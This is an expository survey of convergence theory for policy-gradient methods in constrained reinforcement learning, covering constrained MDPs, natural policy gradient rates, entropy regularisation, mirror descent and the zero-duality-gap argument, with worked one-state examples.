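# Convergence guarantees for policy-gradient methods in constrained reinforcement learning

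## The constrained problem and what a guarantee states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the expected total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, either a cost whose expected total must stay at or below a limit or a utility whose expected total must stay at or above one. Policy-gradient methods, which change the parameters of the behaviour in small steps along an estimated slope, are a common way to solve both problems. For a long time, researchers could prove little more about these methods in the constrained case than that they eventually converge. Since 2020, several groups have proved stronger theorems that bound how far such a method can be from the best permissible behaviour after a given number of updates.

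*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) describes a typical task. A simulated Mars rover starts in the top left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal in the top right corner. Shorter paths have more rocks along them. The rover sometimes moves at random instead of in the chosen direction, so every short cut risks a crash, which ends the run. The designer wants the shortest route that keeps the probability of failure below a threshold, such as 0.01.

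The designer could instead subtract a penalty for risk from the reward and tune its weight by hand. Tessler and colleagues tried this on simulated robots whose average motor torque had to stay below 25%. On a running robot, a weight of 0.00001 left the torque at 40.8%. A weight of 0.1 reduced it to 13.9%, but the reward fell to −0.4, compared with 2,989.5 without a penalty. On a humanoid robot, the same weight of 0.1 left the torque at 28.5%, still above the limit. With a constraint, the designer specifies the limit and the algorithm has to find the weight.

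### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual model for such tasks is the discounted constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The version here follows *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It has finitely many states s (for the rover, the cells of the grid) and actions a (the directions). Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Each state-action pair has a reward r(s, a) and a utility g(s, a), both between 0 and 1. The first state comes from an initial distribution ρ. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state.

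A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, weights the steps, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total, one for the reward and one for the utility:

V_r(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

V_g(π) = E[ g(s₀, a₀) + γ g(s₁, a₁) + γ² g(s₂, a₂) + … ]

V_r(π) and V_g(π) both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The constrained problem is to maximise V_r(π) over all policies with V_g(π) ≥ b, where b is the limit. Ding and colleagues treat a single constraint for convenience and note that their results extend to several constraints.

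Some papers state the same problem with costs instead of utilities. *CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021), for instance, maximises reward while keeping each of several expected total costs below its own limit. Reversing the sign of a cost c turns its upper limit d into a lower limit on a utility. Using g = 1 − c instead of −c keeps the utility between 0 and 1, and the condition V_c ≤ d becomes V_g ≥ 1/(1−γ) − d.

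Two features of the definition matter for safety. The limit applies to an expectation, or average over many runs, so a policy can meet it even when many individual runs violate it. Discounting also reduces the weight of later events, so with γ = 0.9, an event at step 20 has a weight of about 0.12. The practical tasks above fit this definition only loosely, because the rover's limit is on a probability and the torque limit is on an undiscounted average over time.

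### An example with one state

The smallest problem in which the constraint changes what kind of policy is best has one state and two actions. Action A gives reward 1 and utility 0, and action B gives reward 0 and utility 1. Let γ = 0.9, so that the discount weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, ... sum to 10, and let b = 5. A policy is a single number p, the probability of picking A, with V_r = 10p and V_g = 10(1 − p). The constraint requires p ≤ 1/2, and reward grows with p, so the best policy picks each action half the time and earns V_r = 5.

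Two quantities measure how good a policy is. The optimality gap is the best feasible reward value, V_r^⋆, minus the policy's reward value, V_r. The constraint error is the amount by which the policy's V_g falls short of b, or zero if V_g is at least b.

| Policy | V_r | V_g | Optimality gap | Constraint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| A with probability 0.6 | 6 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
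| A with probability 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Neither deterministic policy works, because always picking A misses the utility limit entirely and always picking B earns no reward, so the optimal policy has to randomise. By contrast, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) recall in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that an unconstrained problem has a deterministic optimal policy that is best from every starting state. In the example without the constraint, that policy is "always A".

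Whether a policy needs randomness depends on what information it uses. A deterministic policy that also uses the time step could alternate between B and A, starting with B, and achieve a return of 4.74 with a utility of 5.26. The policies in these theorems depend only on the current state, so in a problem with one state, the only thing to adjust is the probability of each action.

### Advantages, occupancy and the policy gradient

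To improve a policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions do better than the policy's own average. Let Q_r(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s once and following π afterwards, and let V_r(s) be the value of following π from s throughout. Their difference is the advantage,

Adv_r(s, a) = Q_r(s, a) − V_r(s),

and the utility has an advantage Adv_g of the same form. In the example Adv_r is 1 − p for action A and −p for action B. One extra choice of A yields 1 where the policy would on average have yielded p, and nothing changes afterwards because there is only one state to return to.

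Gradient methods also need a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters. The standard choice in this literature is the softmax policy, which keeps one real number θ(s, a) for each state-action pair and turns these into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_a′ exp θ(s, a′)

A softmax policy's parameters can take any real values, and the action probabilities will still be positive and sum to one. The policy can represent any policy that gives every action positive probability, but it approaches a deterministic policy only as parameters go to infinity.

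One more object ties values and gradients together. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair,

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

where the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. (Ding and colleagues leave the factor out, so that their version sums to 1/(1−γ).) The value of a policy is the occupancy-weighted sum of rewards, V_r = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) / (1−γ), and likewise for V_g.

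The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the value rises fastest. It equals 1/(1−γ) times the average of Adv_r(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s), with state-action pairs weighted by d. For the softmax policy this reduces to a simple formula for each parameter:

∂V_r / ∂θ(s, a) = d(s, a) Adv_r(s, a) / (1−γ)

A step along the gradient therefore raises the parameters of actions with positive advantage, most of all for state-action pairs that come up often. Since the weights are the policy's visiting frequencies, a program can estimate the gradient from simulated runs without knowing the transition probabilities. In the example, the slope for action A is 10p(1−p) for the reward and −10p(1−p) for the utility, so ascent on the reward alone pushes p towards 1 and past the limit. Most of the theorems concern a rescaled version of this step, the natural policy gradient.

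### Linear in occupancy, nonconvex in the parameters

Seen through the occupancy measure, the constrained problem is easy. Reward and utility are linear in d. The arrays d that some policy can produce are exactly the non-negative ones that satisfy a balance equation for each state s′:

Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1−γ) ρ(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

The left side is the share of time spent in s′, and the right side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting in s′ or by moving to it. These equations are also linear, so the whole problem is a linear programme, meaning that it maximises a linear function under linear constraints. A solution d gives the policy π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ_a′ d(s, a′). In the one-state example, the programme maximises d(A) subject to d(A) + d(B) = 1 and d(B) ≥ 1/2.

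Solving the linear programme requires the transition probabilities. It also requires one variable for every state-action pair, which rules it out for a robot whose state is a long list of angles and velocities. Ding and colleagues give three reasons for searching over policies instead: the search works directly on the values of interest, it can handle large state spaces through a compact parametrisation such as a neural network, and it can use gradient estimates from simulation.

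Parametrising the policy with a softmax can make the problem non-convex. A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and its feasible set is convex, meaning that the point halfway between any two feasible points is also feasible. In a convex problem, following the slope uphill leads to the global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the value is not concave in the softmax parameters, even without constraints. Ding and colleagues showed that adding a constraint can make the feasible set non-convex too, using a counterexample small enough to follow by hand.

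The example has two states in which there is a choice. In the first, going "up" ends the run with utility 1 and no reward, and going "right" leads to the second state. There, "up" ends the run with reward 1 and utility 1, and "right" ends it with neither. Suppose there is no discounting and the expected utility must be at least 0.9. One policy goes right in the first state with probability 10/11 and then up with probability 10/11. Another goes up in the first state with probability 10/11 and up in the second with probability only 1/11. Both are feasible, with a utility of 111/121, or about 0.92. Their softmax parameters are opposites, so the midpoint between them has all parameters at zero and picks every action with probability 1/2. Its utility is 0.75, which is below the limit. A similar pair of policies, with odds of 3 to 1 in place of 10 to 1, shows that the reward is not concave. Their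 rewards are 9/16 and 1/16, which average 5/16, but the reward at the midpoint is only 4/16.

Averaging the occupancy measures of the first pair instead gives a policy that goes right half the time and then up with probability 101/121, about 83%. Its utility is again 0.92. The trouble therefore comes from the parameters, not from the problem itself. The later proofs use this difference between parameters and occupancy measures.

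A gradient method that works in parameter space is not automatically guaranteed to reach a global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues describe the "folklore guarantee" for policy gradients as convergence to a stationary point, where the objective's gradient is zero. That point can be the best policy, but it can also be a poor one on a plateau. Adding a constraint makes matters worse because the method must balance the objective against a second function with the same difficulty.

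### The form of a finite-time guarantee

The newer theorems get past this obstacle, and most of them share one form. An algorithm makes T updates and produces policies π₀, …, π_{T−1}. The theorem then bounds two quantities:

(1/T) Σ_t ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π_t) ) ≤ C₁ / √T

[ b − (1/T) Σ_t V_g(π_t) ]₊ ≤ C₂ / √T

The bracket with the plus sign means "this number, or zero if it is negative". The first line bounds the average optimality gap, and the second bounds the constraint error of the average. Both bounds are needed. In the table, the policy "always A" has a gap of −5, better than optimal, because it violates the constraint, while "always B" has no constraint error but earns less than the optimal reward. The guarantee is global because V_r^⋆ is the value of the best feasible policy anywhere, not just the best one nearby, and it is finite-time because it holds for a specific T. Because the bound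 is proportional to 1/√T, halving it takes four times as many updates, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

Ding and colleagues prove such a theorem for softmax policies with C₁ = 7/(1−γ)² and C₂ = (2/ξ + 4ξ)/(1−γ)², where ξ is a margin by which some policy can exceed the limit b. How useful such a result is depends on details that the shorthand "1/√T" omits.

The inequalities here describe an average over all T policies, which need not resemble the final one. Xu and colleagues bound the error of a policy that their algorithm draws at random from the updates at which the estimated costs were within a tolerance of their limits. Neither result, as it stands, applies to the last policy in the run, which most people would keep.

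In the bound above, T counts updates, each made with exact knowledge of values and gradients. Real training estimates these from simulated runs, which requires many more trajectories. For errors of size ε, Ding and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε² exact updates, but 1/ε⁴ sampled trajectories when values and gradients are estimated. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is ten thousand updates compared with a hundred million trajectories. T also has to be fixed before training starts, because one of the step sizes in the theorem is proportional to 1/√T, so the bound does not describe how the error changes as a single run gets longer.

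The constants determine how large T must be before a bound is informative. With γ = 0.9, C₁ is 700. In the one-state example, no average gap can exceed 5, so the bound tells us nothing until T passes 19,600, and bringing it down to 0.5 takes nearly two million updates. These are worst-case figures, and an actual run may converge far sooner. They worsen quickly as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies C₁ by a hundred, while the values themselves grow only tenfold. Neither constant contains the number of states or actions, which is unusual and an advantage of the method.

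Ding and colleagues' theorem assumes one parameter for every state-action pair, exact evaluation, and a margin ξ above zero. When ξ is very small, the term 2/ξ in C₂ is very large. If a neural network replaces the table of parameters, the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink to zero as T grows, because the network may be unable to represent the policy the proof needs.

### Earlier results, asymptotic or local

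Policy-gradient methods for constrained problems predate these bounds. In *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, Borkar (2005) analysed a scheme in which an actor adjusts the policy while a critic estimates its values. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, describe it as the first actor-critic algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes. It handled long-run average costs and kept a separate table entry for each state. In *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, Bhatnagar (2010) moved to discounted costs and several constraints, and replaced the table with approximate value estimates.

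The analysis behind such algorithms separates timescales. The critic updates fastest, the policy more slowly, and the Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes constraint violations, slowest of all. In the limit, each component can therefore be analyzed as if the slower ones were fixed. Tessler and colleagues' conditions on the step sizes are typical. The step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the iterates can travel as far as they need to, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must also tend to zero. Under these conditions, together with standard ones on stability and noise, the iterates converge with probability one. The argument gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't limit how badly the algorithm can perform over any finite stretch of training.

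What the iterates converge to is a separate matter. Tessler and colleagues prove convergence to a fixed point, which they describe as a local minimum, and they can show that it satisfies the constraint only on the assumption that every local minimum of the constraint cost does so. Their own experiments illustrate what a limit theorem leaves open. Of six robots trained with their method under the 25% torque limit, three finished slightly above it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%. A theorem about infinitely many updates cannot tell a user whether an excess of 1.7 points is normal for a run of that length. (The experiments used neural networks and a different policy update, so the theorem covers them only loosely in any case.)

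Finite-time bounds do not solve this problem by themselves. Panda and Bhatnagar show that, for constrained actor-critic methods with long-run average costs, on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the squared length of a gradient below ε. This is the gradient of the cost plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers, and a small value shows only that the method has come close to a stationary point. In the one-state example, a softmax policy that picks A once in a thousand steps easily meets the constraint, so the multiplier can be zero and the gradient is just the slope of the reward, about 0.01. The method appears to have nearly converged, although the policy earns only 0.01 when 5 is achievable.

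## Convergence rates without constraints

In unconstrained reinforcement learning, gradients can also be small at bad policies. Researchers have nevertheless proved since 2019 that several policy-gradient methods converge to the global optimum in this setting, often at known rates. Researchers use tools from these proofs to study constrained problems, and they compare the constrained rates with the unconstrained ones. Without a constraint, we can drop the subscript r, so V and Adv refer to the reward, and V^⋆ is the highest value any policy can reach. The theorems assume that the algorithm knows values and gradients exactly.

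### The performance difference lemma

Nearly all of these proofs start from an identity that Agarwal and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford. For any two policies π and π′,

V(π) − V(π′) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d_π(s, a) Adv_π′(s, a)

The difference in value between π and π′ equals the average advantage, measured under π′, of the actions that π takes in the states it visits. Along a run of π, the advantage of the action at time t is, in expectation, the reward at t plus γV_π′(s_{t+1}) minus V_π′(s_t). When these advantages are discounted and summed over t, all the V_π′ terms cancel except the first, leaving the total discounted reward of π minus the value of π′.

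In the one-state example, let π pick A with probability p and π′ pick it with probability p′. The average advantage is p(1 − p′) − (1 − p)p′ = p − p′, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) = 10 gives 10p − 10p′, which is the difference between the two policies' values.

The identity is exact for any two policies, so it does not need concavity, which is lost under the softmax parametrisation. Setting π to the optimal policy expresses the current policy's optimality gap as a weighted average of the current policy's advantages, which an algorithm can compute. The weights, however, are the optimal policy's visitation frequencies, which are unknown in advance.

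### The natural policy gradient as multiplicative weights

Because the plain softmax gradient weights each advantage by d(s, a), an action that the policy rarely tries gets a tiny push even if it is excellent. The natural policy gradient (NPG) multiplies the gradient by the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to each parameter. For tabular softmax policies, this cancels the weight d(s, a). With step size α, the update is

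π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) exp( α Adv_t(s, a) / (1−γ) ) / Z_t(s)

where Z_t(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the multiplicative weights rule from online learning, applied separately in every state. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives an equivalent form: the current policy is the initial one times the exponential of all past Q values, added up with their step sizes.

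In the one-state example with α = 0.01 log 2, each update multiplies the odds of A against B by the same factor, and the odds double every ten updates. A policy that picks A once in a thousand steps needs about 100 updates to reach even odds, compared with about 7,300 for plain gradient ascent with the same step size.

### The 1/T bound for the final policy

Agarwal and colleagues prove that NPG, started from the uniform policy with any constant step size α > 0, satisfies

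V^⋆ − V(π_T) ≤ log|A| / (αT) + 1 / ((1−γ)² T)

where |A| is the number of actions. The proof needs one more quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ), which measures how far a distribution q is from p and is never negative.

The argument begins by taking logarithms in the update rule, which expresses each advantage through the change in the policy:

Adv_t(s, a) / (1−γ) = (1/α) [ log( π_{t+1}(a | s) / π_t(a | s) ) + log Z_t(s) ]

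Inserting this into the performance difference lemma, with the optimal policy π^⋆ as the comparison, gives

V^⋆ − V(π_t) = (1/α) E_{s∼d^⋆} [ KL(π^⋆ ‖ π_t) − KL(π^⋆ ‖ π_{t+1}) + log Z_t(s) ]

where d^⋆ contains the state visits of π^⋆ and the divergences compare action probabilities in state s. The gap at step t is thus the progress towards the optimal policy plus a remainder, log Z_t.

The remainder is never negative, because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. A further use of the lemma, now comparing π_{t+1} with π_t, shows that the remainder is also paid for by improvement. For every distribution μ of starting states,

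V_μ(π_{t+1}) − V_μ(π_t) ≥ ((1−γ)/α) E_{s∼μ} [ log Z_t(s) ] ≥ 0

Since μ is arbitrary, the proof can set it equal to d^⋆. The unknown weights are then not a problem, because the algorithm improves the value from every starting state at once.

When the gaps are summed from t = 0 to T − 1, the divergences telescope, leaving at most the initial one, which is no larger than log|A| if the initial policy is uniform. The improvements telescope too, and their sum cannot exceed the range of the value, 1/(1−γ). With the factor 1/(1−γ) from the improvement inequality, the gaps sum to at most log|A|/α + 1/(1−γ)². Dividing by T bounds the average gap. The value never falls, so the final policy is at least as good as the average and satisfies the same bound. This last step fails under constraints, because the reward may have to fall for the utility to recover.

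When the step size α is at least (1−γ)² log|A|, the bound is at most 2/((1−γ)²T), or 200/T for γ = 0.9, regardless of the number of states and actions. An earlier analysis by Shani and colleagues, which used decreasing step sizes, gave a rate of only 1/√T.

Actual runs can be much faster. In the one-state example with α = 0.01 log 2, the odds of A reach 1,024 to 1 after 100 updates, so the gap is about 0.01, while the bound is 2. Yet no bound that covers all problems can beat 1/T at a constant step size. Let the rewards of the two actions differ by Δ instead of 1. Starting from even odds, the gap after T updates is

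(Δ/(1−γ)) / ( 1 + exp( αΔT/(1−γ) ) )

For a fixed Δ, the gap shrinks geometrically. But for each large T, some problem with Δ = (1−γ)/(αT) still has a gap of about 0.27/(αT). Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same conclusion from a lower bound by Khodadadian and colleagues. The two rates are compatible. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) cites a recent proof that NPG's eventual rate on any one problem is exactly geometric, with an exponent proportional to Δ.

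### Gradient domination and the mismatch coefficient

Methods that follow the plain gradient have to deal with the unknown weights differently. A function has the gradient domination property if the distance to its maximum is at most a constant times some measure of its gradient, which rules out bad stationary points. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities themselves:

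V^⋆ − V(π) ≤ (D/(1−γ)) max_π̄ (π̄ − π) · ∇_π V_μ(π), with D = max_s d^⋆(s)/μ(s)

Here μ is the distribution of starting states in training, and the maximum is the steepest slope towards any other policy π̄. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is at most the average of the best advantage in each state, weighted by the optimal policy's visits. The slope contains the same advantages but weights them by the current policy's visits. Replacing the optimal policy's weights with the current policy's multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of the former to the latter. This ratio is at most D/(1−γ), because state s receives at least a share (1−γ)μ(s) of the visits under every policy.

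D is the distribution mismatch coefficient. If the optimal policy spends 20% of its time in a state where only 1% of training runs begin, D is at least 20. If no run begins there, D is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound. The usual remedy is a coverage assumption, which requires μ to be positive in every state. If μ is uniform, D is at most the number of states.

Agarwal and colleagues use a chain of H + 2 states to show that some such condition is necessary. Every run starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and the policy picks the right action with probability below 1/4 in each state. With H = 600 and γ = 600/601, the gradient is smaller than 10^−71, although the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. Higher derivatives can be just as small, so methods that escape flat regions by measuring curvature do not help.

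Gradient domination gives a convergence rate for projected gradient ascent, which takes a gradient step on the probabilities and then moves to the nearest valid policy. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for the best policy found is of order 1/√T. In the one-state example, this bound guarantees a gap of 0.5 only after about 460 million updates, compared with 400 for NPG. Later analyses improved the order to 1/T, and *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* credits a 2025 paper with a version that holds for any constant step size.

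### Why plain softmax policy gradient can be so slow

With softmax parameters, gradient domination holds only in a weaker form. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that the length of the gradient is at least a constant times the product of the gap and the smallest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action in any state. They prove that this probability stays above some positive number c throughout the run if μ covers every state.

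For a small enough step, the improvement is at least proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so the gaps δ_t satisfy δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t − kδ_t² for some k > 0. Hence 1/δ_t grows by at least k per update, and δ_t is at most 1/(kt). Mei and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order 1/t for every problem, so the 1/t order is tight. The bound does not specify the size of k, which is proportional to c² and depends on the path the algorithm takes.

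Their experiment with one state, no future rewards and three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1 shows how much this matters. Starting from probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the first two probabilities are exchanged, it takes more than 7,000. The second action is then five times as likely as the best one, and its first update is over four times as large. It soon dominates, which brings the average reward near 0.9. The best action then improves slowly because its advantage is only 0.1 and its probability is very small.

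A uniform initial policy prevents this with a single state, but not with many. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with at most three actions per state in which plain softmax policy gradient needs at least

(c₁/α) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

updates to bring the average gap down to 0.07. |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds with exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and a uniform μ, so poor coverage is not to blame. It requires γ above 0.96, a very large number of states, and a step size below (1−γ)²/5, a range that includes the steps for which the convergence proofs work.

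The problem is a chain whose length is proportional to 1/(1−γ). In each main state, one action ends the run immediately for a reward of about one half. The best action gives no immediate reward and leads to earlier links, where a policy can earn a total near 1 only if it already acts well there. Until the earlier links have converged, the best action looks worst, and its probability keeps falling. By the time its advantage turns positive, the probability is so small that the gradient barely moves it. Each link takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed two links earlier. Ignoring constants, if one link takes a million updates, the link two places later takes at least about a billion, and the link two places after that takes over ten trillion.

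Li and colleagues warn against ranking algorithms by upper bounds alone, since a loose bound may reflect a weak proof. Their lower bound rules out that explanation here. With γ = 0.97 and rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues' theorem guarantees that NPG reaches the same accuracy within about 63,500 updates, regardless of the number of states.

### Entropy regularisation

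Adding a bonus for randomness to the objective speeds up both methods. The regularised value is

V_τ(π) = V(π) + (τ/(1−γ)) E_{s∼d_π} [ −Σ_a π(a | s) log π(a | s) ]

where the bracket is the entropy of the policy's choice in state s and τ > 0 is the weight of the bonus. The regularised problem has a unique optimal policy, which picks actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_τ(s, a)/τ). This policy loses at most τ log|A|/(1−γ) of the original value. In the one-state example with τ = 0.5, it picks A 88% of the time and loses 1.2, within the limit of 3.5.

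Mei and colleagues attribute the plain gradient's speed-up to the shape of the objective. With the entropy bonus, the length of the gradient is at least proportional to the square root of the gap δ_t, rather than to the gap itself. The recursion becomes δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − k)δ_t, so the gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per update, which is linear convergence. The factor still depends on how small the action probabilities become.

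For NPG the rate is explicit. Chi and colleagues present a theorem of Cen and colleagues: for α ≤ (1−γ)/τ, the regularised gap from any starting state is at most

(15(1 + τ log|A|)/(1−γ)) (1 − ατ)^(T−1)

The proof uses the Bellman operator, which improves an estimate of the values by looking one step ahead. With or without the entropy bonus, each application shrinks the error by a factor of γ. At the largest permitted step size, 1 − ατ equals γ, so NPG shrinks the error by the same factor.

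A small τ keeps the bias from the bonus small, so the original problem can still be solved precisely. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, a target gap of 0.01 can be split into 0.005 for the bias and 0.005 for the regularised gap. Guaranteeing this takes about 100 updates, compared with 20,000 under the 200/T bound for unregularised NPG.

Most of this theory concerns tabular policies. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the linear rate to continuous states and actions. They assume that the regularised Q values are linear in given features, up to a term that depends only on the state, and they analyse the limit of infinitely small steps.

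### Growing step sizes

Policy mirror descent can also converge at a geometric rate without the bonus if the step size grows. This family of methods chooses the next policy by trading off its average Q value against its distance from the current one. When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, policy mirror descent is NPG.

Let δ_t be the gap and K_t the average divergence of the current policy from the optimal one, scaled by 1/(1−γ). *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization and Linear Convergence* (2023) derives a recursion that, with exact values, reads

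ν(δ_{t+1} − δ_t) + δ_t ≤ (K_t − K_{t+1})/α_t

where ν is a mismatch coefficient. If each step is at least ν/(ν−1) times the previous one, the sum of the gap and a suitably weighted divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/ν per update. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved linear convergence in this way, with a factor that is γ at best. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, removed the mismatch coefficient and reached the factor γ with steps that also adapt to the current policy.

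If these steps grow by a factor of 1/γ per update and γ = 0.9, the step after 100 updates is over 37,000 times the first. NPG with such large steps is almost the same as policy iteration, the classical method that switches entirely to the action with the highest Q value in every state. Policy iteration has long been known to converge geometrically with factor γ. The geometric rates therefore show that policy-gradient methods can match dynamic programming when values are exact, but not that they surpass it.

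Recent work has extended these results. *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) obtains a 1/T bound for the final policy with a constant step size, then gets a linear rate by restarting the algorithm, with each restart halving the bound on the gap. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a 1/T rate for tasks that end after H steps. Less is known about plain softmax policy gradient with linear features. According to *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), its global convergence was an open question even when the features represent the rewards exactly.

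Policy iteration returns a deterministic policy, so it cannot find the randomised optimum of the constrained one-state example, whatever fixed weight it gives to the utility.

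## Lagrange multipliers and the duality argument

A fixed weight on the utility turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Many constrained algorithms adjust this weight during training, and their convergence proofs use Lagrangian duality, which relates the best weight to the best feasible policy. Duality arguments normally require a convex problem. This problem is not convex in the policy's parameters, but the arguments still work because reward and utility are linear in the occupancy measure.

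### The Lagrangian and the dual function

For a policy π and a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ ( V_g(π) − b )

The multiplier λ converts utility into units of reward. The Lagrangian subtracts λ for each unit by which a policy's utility falls below the limit b and adds λ for each unit above it. With λ fixed, the term −λb is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward r + λg.

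The dual function is the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given price:

D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ)

The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies (it is unrelated to the mismatch coefficient D). The best feasible policy has V_g ≥ b, so its Lagrangian is at least V_r^⋆, and D(λ) is an upper bound on V_r^⋆ for every λ ≥ 0. The dual problem is to find the multiplier λ^⋆ that minimises this bound. For each policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and a maximum of straight lines is convex, so the dual problem is convex however the policy is parametrised. The duality gap is the difference D(λ^⋆) − V_r^⋆.

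In the one-state example, L = 10p + λ(5 − 10p). This is linear in p, so one of the two deterministic policies always attains the maximum. "Always A" gives 10 − 5λ and "always B" gives 5λ, hence

D(λ) = max(10, 10λ) − 5λ

D(λ) falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 5 at λ = 1 and then rises. So λ^⋆ = 1, and D(λ^⋆) equals the best feasible reward of 5.

### Why the duality gap is zero

If the example allowed only the two deterministic policies, the dual function would be the same, with a minimum of 5, but the only feasible policy would be "always B", which earns no reward. This would leave a duality gap of 5, which randomised policies close.

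Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero over the set of all policies if rewards are bounded and the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy π̄ exceeds the limit b by a margin ξ > 0, so V_g(π̄) ≥ b + ξ. Altman had already shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that linear programmes over occupancy measures have no gap under appropriate conditions.

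The proof by Paternain and colleagues studies how the best reward changes with the limit:

v(τ) = max { V_r(π) : V_g(π) ≥ b + τ }

so that v(0) = V_r^⋆. Take two values of τ and an optimal policy for each. The average of their occupancy measures also satisfies the balance equations, because these are linear, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward and utility are the averages of the other two policies' values. It therefore meets the average of the two limits, and the best reward at that limit is at least the average of the two best rewards. The same holds for unequal weights, which makes v concave.

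A concave function lies on or below its tangents. Since v cannot rise as the limit gets stricter, its slope at τ = 0 is −λ^⋆ for some λ^⋆ ≥ 0, and

v(τ) ≤ V_r^⋆ − λ^⋆ τ for every τ

If v has a corner at 0, any line that touches it there from above can be used. Every policy π meets the limit b + τ with τ = V_g(π) − b, so V_r(π) ≤ V_r^⋆ − λ^⋆(V_g(π) − b). Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ^⋆) ≤ V_r^⋆ for every policy, and hence D(λ^⋆) ≤ V_r^⋆. Since D is also an upper bound on V_r^⋆, D(λ^⋆) = V_r^⋆. In the example, v(τ) = 5 − τ for τ between −5 and 5, so the slope is −1.

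This argument does not depend on the softmax parameters, which determine how an algorithm moves from one policy to another but not which pairs of reward and utility are achievable. Ding and colleagues note that duality holds for tabular softmax policies once the class includes their limits, the policies that give some actions probability zero. *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues) extends the result to problems whose objectives are concave in the occupancy measure and whose constraints are convex in it, such as imitating an expert under a cost limit. The argument assumes a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap when these probabilities are uncertain.

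### A bound on the multiplier

The Slater policy π̄ also limits how large λ^⋆ can be. D(λ^⋆) is a maximum over all policies, so it is at least the Lagrangian of π̄:

V_r^⋆ = D(λ^⋆) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ^⋆ ( V_g(π̄) − b ) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ^⋆ ξ

Rearranging gives

λ^⋆ ≤ ( V_r^⋆ − V_r(π̄) ) / ξ

The numerator is the reward lost by moving from the optimal policy to the Slater policy, and the denominator is the margin gained. In the example, "always B" loses 5 units of reward and gains a margin of 5, so the bound is 1, which equals λ^⋆.

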